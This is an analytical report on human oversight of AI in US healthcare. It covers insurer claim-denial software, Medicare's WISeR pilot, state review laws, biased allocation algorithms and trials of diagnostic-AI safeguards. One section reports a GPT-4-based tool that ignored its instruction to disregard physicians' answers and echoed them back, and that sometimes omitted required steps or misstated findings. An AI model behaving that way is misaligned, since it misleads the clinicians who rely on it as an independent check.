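Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to describe the system as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. The company also said that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. That is true of the test already done, but a patient left with a $350 bill may decline a later test.

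ProPublica's account is based on company documents and former staff, and is not a court finding. The Hospitalist describes a California lawsuit in which two Cigna members made similar allegations. Their complaint also gives the figure of 1.2 seconds, but this adds little independent support because it may come from the same records.

The records also suggest why the reviews were so short. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that the change would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and a medical director read the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. A proper review would therefore have cost more than the refusal saved. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If a law required insurers to review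 such claims properly, paying the claims would often be cheaper.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth face a proposed class action over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used it to deny coverage for this care, in breach of patients' insurance agreements. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

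In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make members' claim decisions. The case may therefore end without establishing how accurate the software is.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents, including records of how the company developed and used nH Predict, how its internal AI board oversaw the tool, and how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. These records could show whether reviewers were free to disagree with the software. The company does not have to disclose the source code, the data or the medical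 guidelines behind the tool.

According to a 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, cited in the order, UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the company changed its contractor and its software together, so the figure cannot isolate the software's effect. It also does not show how many of the refusals were wrong.

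By August 2026 the court had not ruled on the merits, so the claim that nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement remained an allegation. In May the court had reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. On 10 August UnitedHealth asked to amend its defence. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that the company waited too long to raise a filed-rate defence, which would limit the court's power to award damages based on premiums that regulators had accepted.

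### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US government's insurance for people who are 65 or over or have disabilities. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, or approval in advance. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which introduced it for about a dozen kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The treatments include spinal injections for pain, some knee surgery, and skin substitutes, which are materials that doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. Each state has one technology company handling the requests.

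CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows software to approve a request without human involvement but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. After a refusal, the patient's doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway and appeal if Medicare refuses the claim. If a doctor never asks for approval, the claim is reviewed before payment.

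CMS pays each company a percentage of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. It takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds, and it reduces payments to companies with low quality scores, which depend partly on audits of their decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme and published about 1,000 pages of them. EFF (2026) reports that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that increased the refusals it is paid for by 20% and took the full 10% reduction would still earn 8% more. However, CMS can also withhold payment or end a company's participation.

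Early figures from Texas suggest that human review changes many outcomes. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved initially, rising to 84% after a physician's review. Physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that initially failed. Some of these may have succeeded because the clinic sent missing documents, so the figures do not prove that physicians were correcting the software's mistakes. They also do not show how many of the remaining 16 refusals were justified.

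The records EFF obtained contain more about delay than about accuracy. CMS says the companies should answer within 72 hours, but many requests took longer and one went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate does not prove error, because CMS chose treatments it considered prone to waste. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for slow responses rather than inaccurate AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies over problems including backlogs and questionable patterns of refusals.

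For some patients, the main burden was lost time. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had received spinal injections every quarter for several years. He learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and spent ten hours travelling to get one injection. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the pilot, said that it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care".

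Patients in the six states have since received less of the targeted care. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared those states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, spinal injections fell by 15.0% and the other treatments by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the study found no significant fall in treatments that do not yet need approval, which supports the view that WISeR caused the decline. The researchers could not tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary.

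Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports that the decline in injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three. Some of the early decline may have come from confusion and delay, which should ease as clinics learn the process. The decline in the other treatments barely changed.

WISeR has so far survived attempts to end it. A House committee voted in June to bar its funding, but in July the Senate defeated a repeal along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). CMS has postponed including two of the planned treatments. A 2025 planning document lists possible additions, including MRI scans and cancer treatment. A wrong refusal or a long wait for these could do much more harm than for the elective treatments now covered.

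### What the state laws require

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue must make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which would be difficult without opening the patient's file.

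Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a medical director to "individually review the denial" before an insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorisation request as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

As introduced, Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have barred AI from denying any claim that involved medical judgement. The enacted version doesn't mention AI, so the director can consider a software recommendation as long as it isn't the only basis for the decision. Its wording also covers simple rules such as PxDx, which an insurer might claim are not AI.

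Arizona used to require the medical director to sign each written refusal of prior authorisation. Since September 2025, insurers only have to keep an internal record of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. A signature identifies a responsible person but is poor evidence that they reviewed the case, since van Terheyden's refusal letter was signed.

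| | California SB 1120 | Arizona HB 2175 | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must decide or review a refusal | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | The insurer's medical director | A clinician with relevant expertise |
| What the reviewer must do | Consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | Review each refusal individually and use independent judgement | Review every refusal |
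| May software approve alone? | Apparently yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on delay | Software may not delay care on grounds of medical necessity | None in the bill | Target of 72 hours |
| Minimum review time or detection rate | None | None | None, but audits affect pay |

Both state laws require reviewers to do more than sign a decision. California's comes closer to defining an adequate review because it specifies the information the reviewer must consider. Arizona's wording rules out signing 50 refusals with one click, but it is unclear whether the director must open the patient's record. Neither law requires an insurer to show that its reviewers catch wrong recommendations. An insurer could meet the wording of either law while giving each reviewer too many cases to read.

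Earlier rules had the same weakness. Many states already expected a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. When ProPublica described PxDx to Maryland's insurance regulator, it replied that a director who only rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with existing law. A new statute will change little unless regulators check how reviewers work.

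The laws cover refusals based on medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer rejects a request on the grounds that a document is missing, even if its software overlooked the document. State rules also generally do not apply to traditional Medicare or to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and federal law overrides many of them for private Medicare plans.

### Software that may approve but not refuse

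All three sets of rules allow asymmetric automation, in which software may approve a request alone but a person must take part in any refusal. The main argument for this is that the two kinds of error have different consequences. If the software wrongly approves Marsh's scan, she gets a test her doctor wanted and the insurer loses some money. If it wrongly refuses the scan, her cancer may go undiagnosed. The test by consequence described earlier therefore supports a human check on refusals.

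The arrangement also saves reviewers' time. If software approves 62 of every 100 requests, clinicians read only 38 and can spend more than twice as long on each. Patients whose requests clearly meet the criteria get an answer at once. The CMS document cites a pilot at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts in which an automated tool processed 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time.

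Wrong approvals also waste money. Medicare's traditional programme made $34.0 billion in improper payments in 2026, or 7.3% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*. Much of this may reflect missing paperwork rather than unnecessary care, so the figure does not measure wrong approvals. Spending on skin substitutes is a clearer warning. Medicare's average per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to a KFF analysis cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. A dishonest supplier who learned which details trigger automatic approval could put them in every request.

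Unnecessary treatment can also injure patients. CMS cites a 2019 study of Medicare claims, which estimated that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. Automatic approval is riskier for spinal surgery than for a blood test, because an insurer can recover its money but cannot undo an injury from the operation.

Automatic approval makes financial sense when human review would cost more than the wrong payments it prevents. Suppose that 5% of requests for a treatment should be refused and that a reviewer catches 60% of them. Review then prevents three wrong payments per 100 requests, which saves an average of $10.50 per request for a $350 blood test and $636 for a $21,200 skin substitute. If each review costs $100, the insurer should approve the blood tests automatically and have someone check the skin substitutes. This rough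 calculation leaves out the harm from delay, wrong refusals and unnecessary treatment, but it suggests that whether AI may approve requests without human review should depend on the treatment.

Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, proposed the most extreme form of asymmetric automation. According to records EFF obtained, the company told CMS about a month before launch that its software was not fully functional, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was. This plan ruled out wrong refusals but offered no protection against waste.

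The human check on refusals can also be weaker than it looks. A clinician who sees only the requests that the software did not approve knows that they failed in some way, and may treat the referral as a recommendation to refuse even if the software makes none. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes Cohere Health, the company that handles requests in Texas, as saying that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". Even if that is accurate, the software can still influence refusals through the cases it does not approve.

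An insurer can also make the software stricter without breaking the rule that a doctor must make every refusal. If it raises the standard for automatic approval, more requests go to human review. Patients wait longer, and reviewers have less time for each case unless the insurer hires more of them. The software's settings can therefore affect how carefully doctors review the requests they refuse.

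### When cost stands in for need

Software can also allocate care without refusing anything. Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use software to score patients and offer places to those with the highest scores.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used scoring algorithm. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted cost fairly accurately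 for both groups. It did not use race as an input, so checking the inputs for race would not have revealed the problem.

Black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The system included human review. The software put the highest-scoring patients forward automatically and prompted doctors to consider whether a larger group should join. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Changing what the software predicted worked much better. In a test by the researchers and the developer, a version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%.

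### Predicting missed appointments

Clinics lose time when patients do not turn up, so some use software to predict who will miss an appointment, then book two patients into the same slot. Suppose Marsh's clinic double-books her with another patient because the software gives each a 50% chance of missing the visit. If Marsh arrives, there is a 50% chance the other patient does too, and one of them has to wait. If the clinic sees whoever arrives first, Marsh has about a 25% chance of having to wait, a risk she would not face in a slot of her own.

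Patients may miss appointments because they lack a car, cannot leave work or have no childcare. A scheduling system that correctly predicts who will miss appointments can therefore give the worst slots to people who already find it hardest to attend. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022) examined the case of a clinic whose Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments. They showed that scheduling by predicted risk made Black patients wait longer than others. They also showed that designers could reduce this disparity and keep most of the efficiency by making equal waiting times one of the scheduler's goals.

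Long waits may discourage patients from returning, and each missed visit then raises their predicted risk. A receptionist who checks Marsh's booking will find nothing wrong, because the time is right and the clinic's policy allows double-booking. Instead of double-booking her, the clinic could use the same prediction to offer her a lift or a telephone appointment.

### Why checking single cases misses bias

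In both examples, each output can look reasonable on its own. A nurse who reads one patient's care-management score cannot see that patients in another group are sicker at the same score. To find the bias, someone has to compare many patients using a measure of need that does not come from the software.

The same problem arises in insurance. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of requests from one group of patients and 80% from another, although the two groups are equally ill. A reviewer who handles 20 requests from each group would expect to see about two refusals in the first and four in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 1,000 requests from each group, the insurer would refuse about 100 and 200, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Individual reviewers rarely see those totals, so the insurer has to compile them from decision records and sampling audits.

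Asymmetric automation, in which software approves straightforward requests without human review, narrows the reviewer's view further. The clinician never sees the approved requests, so cannot notice that similar patients from another group were approved at once. For example, a clinic with few administrative staff might send less complete records, so its patients wait for review while equally ill patients elsewhere get immediate approval. The clinic's patients would wait longer even if the clinician decided every case correctly.

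Other patients never reach a reviewer. Some of the decline in treatment under WISeR may have come from doctors who decided that requesting approval was not worth the trouble. Their patients would have had no refusal to appeal, and even a perfect review of every request would have missed them.

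## Safeguards for diagnostic AI

Hospitals can redesign the review of diagnostic advice to help clinicians notice errors. They can change whether the clinician or the software answers first, attach a warning or an explanation to the advice, or send clinicians only the cases where the software's confidence is low. In some designs the software checks the clinician's work instead, and in a few nobody reviews individual cases. Most of the experiments on these designs used written cases, which don't require examining a patient.

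### Who answers first

Cognitive forcing requires clinicians to answer before they see the AI's answer, so that it cannot influence theirs. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with showing the AI's answer first in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. A custom version of GPT-4 analysed each case, then compared its reasoning with the physician's, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.

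| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians using ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, because the confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect patients most, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

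This trial therefore does not support cognitive forcing, which also did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. But the AI did well on these cases, and when software is usually right, anything that makes physicians rely on it more will tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues did not insert errors into the AI's advice, so they did not measure how often physicians in either group rejected wrong advice.

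Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 decreases were only one point out of four. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

The answer-first design also had a flaw. Physicians pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, compared with 3% in the AI-first group. If Ellen Marsh's doctor typed "pneumonia" and the AI put pneumonia first, the doctor might mistake the repeated answer for an independent second opinion. A hospital could avoid this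 by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until the doctor has committed to one.

Answering first may also take longer. Physicians who did so averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, which was significant. Over 20 patients, that would add about half an hour.

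The software did not always follow its instructions either. In 10% of the answer-first cases, it left out the comparison meant to prompt the physician to reconsider. It also gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same case. In one case, it said a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 37.6°C, below the usual threshold of 38°C. The physician corrected the error.

An earlier trial used the same cases and found no significant benefit from an ordinary LLM. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to their collaborative design, but greater familiarity with generative AI could explain part of it, since 32% of physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

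### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning can tell the clinician which answers need more checking. After their trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning with 72 physicians trained in using LLMs. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The warning combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. A control group saw only the recommendations.

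According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues planned to have three LLMs from different companies each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software would average the ratings. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% average about 82%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% average about 87%, so the light is orange, even though one model's rating is still 60%. Averaging reduces the influence of one badly calibrated model, but it can also mask a low rating from the only model that detected the error.

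Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by about 14 points. The warnings may offset about half of that loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

This is the most direct evidence that a change in presentation can protect physicians from wrong advice. However, the score covers all six cases, so it combines the effect on wrong recommendations with the effect on correct ones. If the warnings made no difference to the three correct recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points, and it could have been larger if the warnings also led physicians to reject some correct advice. A hospital would want to know both effects, because correct advice is far more common in practice than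 it was in the trial. Physicians also saw the accuracy reminder and the traffic light together, so it is unclear whether either would work alone.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy for the light to detect. When researchers insert a mistake into a recommendation, another LLM that would have answered correctly can give it a low rating. But the other models may share ChatGPT's own mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar texts. One of the three models rating the advice was GPT-5.1 itself. A light that turns red for planted errors could therefore stay orange or turn green for ChatGPT's own mistakes.

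The value of a red light also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark wrong recommendations. If only 5% are wrong, that share falls to 30%. Physicians who see mostly false alarms may learn to ignore the red lights, as they do with sepsis alerts.

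### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the clinician check the reasoning as well as the answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the explanation matters. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output, including its uncorrected errors, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

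| | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4 got right | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed correct diagnoses | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

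Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning and a similar share when they saw almost no explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly because GPT-4 gave more correct answers in that format, and radiologists accepted more of them.

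The researchers tried to separate these effects by looking only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format. In those cases, average accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. It still had an advantage in a different analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. The evidence on wrong advice is also thin, because only four of the 20 step-by-step answers were wrong.

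The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Radiologists who followed the first choice in those three cases passed over a correct answer they had been shown.

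A list of diagnoses headed by pneumonia could protect Marsh's doctor from error less than it appears to. The doctor could instead ask the LLM which findings do not fit pneumonia, then check those findings in the record. The experiment did not test this approach, but it would direct the doctor's attention to the patient's data rather than the order of the list.

A wrong answer can come with a good explanation, and the biased X-ray models described earlier misled clinicians even when their output included an explanation. DHInsights reports a dermatology study in which LLM explanations often gave plausible reasons based on unclear features of the skin. Trained clinicians were harder to persuade than people without medical knowledge, but the explanations were not especially helpful for improving accuracy. The best argument for explanations is therefore that a clinician can check them against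 something else, such as the scan.

### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Kenya, reverses the usual roles by having AI check clinicians' work. Its clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor, examine the patient and type their notes. A system called AI Consult reads the notes in the background. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a small one and red for a critical one, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

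Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

In this arrangement, the clinician judges the case first and needs to stop only when the software flags a concern. The alert in the German mammography study worked similarly, appearing only if the radiologist had called a suspicious image normal.

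Penda built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and studied it with OpenAI. OpenAI reports that in the first study, of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the paper on that study, estimates that the tool could prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. According to the paper, the results depended on fitting the tool into clinicians' work and actively encouraging them to use it.

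A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI Consult improved patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which, according to NPR, included death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

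The raw count of treatment failures was slightly higher with AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the result probably changed because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 90 patients to the AI group and 585 to the other. NPR describes the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

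Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference because treatment failure is so rare in primary care.

The notes did improve. When a panel of Kenyan family physicians assessed 2,000 visits, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 71% higher. Better notes do not necessarily mean better care, and the trial found no significant difference in antibiotic use, malaria drug use or the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and the AI cost about four US cents per patient.

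The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. It judged 918 of the AI's recommendations definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases.

In these visits, ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Clinicians fully followed at most about one in five of the good recommendations. Some may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient who could not afford a test. But a hospital that copies this design should expect to spend as much effort on getting clinicians to act on correct alerts as on preventing false ones.

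The software can also check only what clinicians record. Njeri's patient benefited because she had entered his heart rate in the notes. If she had not, the screen might have stayed green, which could have reassured her. The panel's review of red alerts cannot show how many serious errors produced no alert.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Under deferral, the software gives each case a score, such as the estimated probability that an X-ray is abnormal. It reports the X-ray as normal if the score is below a chosen threshold and otherwise passes it to a radiologist.

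Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 500 show a serious abnormality, and its radiologists miss 10% of the abnormal X-rays they read. The table uses invented figures to show three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | X-rays software reports alone | Abnormalities it misses | X-rays radiologists read | Abnormalities they miss | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral, radiologists read everything | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
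| Cautious | 3,000 | 2 | 7,000 | 50 | 52 |
| Moderate | 6,000 | 15 | 4,000 | 49 | 64 |
| Permissive | 8,000 | 60 | 2,000 | 44 | 104 |

Removing the first 3,000 X-rays from the radiologists' workload led to about two extra missed abnormalities. Removing the next 3,000 led to about 12 more, and the final 2,000 to about 40 more. The hospital has to decide how many X-rays to remove, because the software cannot weigh missed disease against staff time.

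Deferral can reduce the total number of missed abnormalities if radiologists use the saved time to read more carefully. If their miss rate fell from 10% to 8%, the cautious threshold would result in about 42 missed abnormalities, down from 50, and the moderate threshold in about 54. If the hospital cut staff instead, neither threshold would result in fewer misses than having radiologists read everything.

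With the moderate threshold, 12% of the remaining X-rays, which radiologists read, are abnormal, compared with 5% of all X-rays. Finding abnormalities more often may help radiologists stay alert. MASAI used a related division of labour but had at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

The design depends on accurate scores. If the software assigns a 1% probability of disease to 1,000 X-rays, about ten should be abnormal. But software may give a confident score to an image unlike any in its training data, and no person would review that image. A hospital therefore has to check the scores on its own patients, including the kinds for whom errors would be most serious, before it chooses a threshold.

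A simple threshold also doesn't account for how accurate the person receiving the case is. If software has an 80% chance of being right about an unusual shadow and the available radiologist has a 70% chance, deferring makes a correct answer less likely. Deferring helps if those chances are 90% and 97%, even though the software is more confident than in the first example. Everett and colleagues describe earlier pathology research in which a model was trained to do best on the cases people found hardest and to recognize when to ask an expert.

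The same idea extends to several experts. The software could send chest images to the radiologist who reads them most accurately, but it has to limit each person's workload and give the remaining cases to the next most suitable reader. It also needs enough past cases with known answers to estimate each reader's accuracy. A hospital may have only a handful of cases of a rare disease per radiologist, so a few lucky or unlucky readings could send later cases to the wrong person.

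### No reviewer for each case

Some software gives a diagnostic result without a clinician checking it. The established example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. The FDA authorised the first such system in 2018. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening later. Other software reports clearly normal chest X-rays by itself and leaves the rest to radiologists.

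When no one reviews each result, the evidence collected before launch has to replace that check. The developer needs to test the finished software in clinics like those that will use it, with the same cameras and ordinary staff. The reference answer should come from experts with better information than a routine reader would have; otherwise, the study would count the routine reader's errors as correct. The results should also include patients whose photographs the software could not assess, because a system that declines every difficult image can look very accurate if the researchers leave those patients out.

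The study must also include enough patients with the disease to estimate sensitivity precisely. If software detects 47 of 50 cases, its sensitivity is 94%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%. With 470 of 500 cases, the interval narrows to about 92% to 96%. If 5% of patients have the disease, a study needs about 10,000 patients to include 500 cases.

For software that reports normal X-rays, the key figure is the share of those reports that are wrong. If experts examined 3,000 X-rays that the software had called normal and found no serious abnormality, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. In a hospital that lets the software report 30,000 X-rays a year as normal, it could miss serious abnormalities in up to about 30 patients a year. The hospital can't get a tighter limit by asking its radiologists to glance at each report, because they might miss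 the same abnormalities.

Retinopathy screening suits this arrangement for reasons that don't apply to most diagnosis. The software checks a standard photograph for one disease, the disease usually develops slowly, and patients return for regular screening, so a missed case may be caught later. Marsh's low blood pressure in the emergency department has none of these features. Even in screening, a person looking at the photograph might notice a different eye disease that the software was not designed to find. The validation covers the software, equipment and patients at the time of the study, so the hospital still needs to check for drift.

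### When adding a clinician lowers accuracy

Several experiments suggest that adding a clinician can make the results of good software worse. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored slightly higher than physicians in either group. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. Participants in the heart-sound experiment also did worse than the AI while it was working well.

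The argument for removing the clinician is that, under the formula given earlier, reviewing very accurate software can add more errors than it corrects.

The evidence for this is weaker than the list of results suggests. In the tool-to-teammate trial, the difference between AI alone and physicians with AI was not statistically significant. The AI suggested seven next steps without ranking them, so the researchers had to assume the first three were its best. The radiology cases came from a public *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. The researchers found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised them but could not rule out that some were in its training data.

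Written cases also favour the software, because Everett and colleagues gave it each patient's history, examination and test results already summarised in a paragraph. In an emergency department, someone would have to notice Marsh's swollen ankles, decide they mattered and record them before any software could use them. Better performance at interpreting records therefore doesn't show that an AI could replace the physician who examines the patient and writes the record.

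Average scores also weight all errors equally, so a physician who lowers the average may still prevent a fatal error. In MASAI, radiologists removed most of the false alarms among the highest-risk mammograms, so human review clearly helped there.

A clinician is also a partial safeguard against a system that breaks. In the heart-sound experiment, participants were nine percentage points less accurate than the AI alone when it worked well, but were right 58% of the time when every recommendation was wrong. On those figures, review would raise average accuracy only if the system were completely broken more than about 13% of the time. No hospital would knowingly run such a system, and the experiment was too artificial to give a reliable threshold. But the calculation suggests that checking every case is an inefficient way to guard against rare breakdowns if the hospital can detect them faster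 than by relying on clinicians to report them.

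## Safeguards for administrative AI

Checking every item is an even poorer use of staff time in administrative work, where volumes are high and most errors do little harm. Suppose a hospital's software sends 10,000 appointment reminders a month and gets 50 of them wrong. At 15 seconds each, staff would need about 42 hours to read them all. If they caught 60% of the errors, they would correct 30, most of which a patient could have resolved by phone. If they also wrongly changed one correct reminder in 300, they would introduce about 33 errors.

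Some hospital technology leaders say that people cannot check everything. In an April 2026 panel discussion reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every instance. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said that "we humans are terrible at vigilance" and that there are not enough people anyway.

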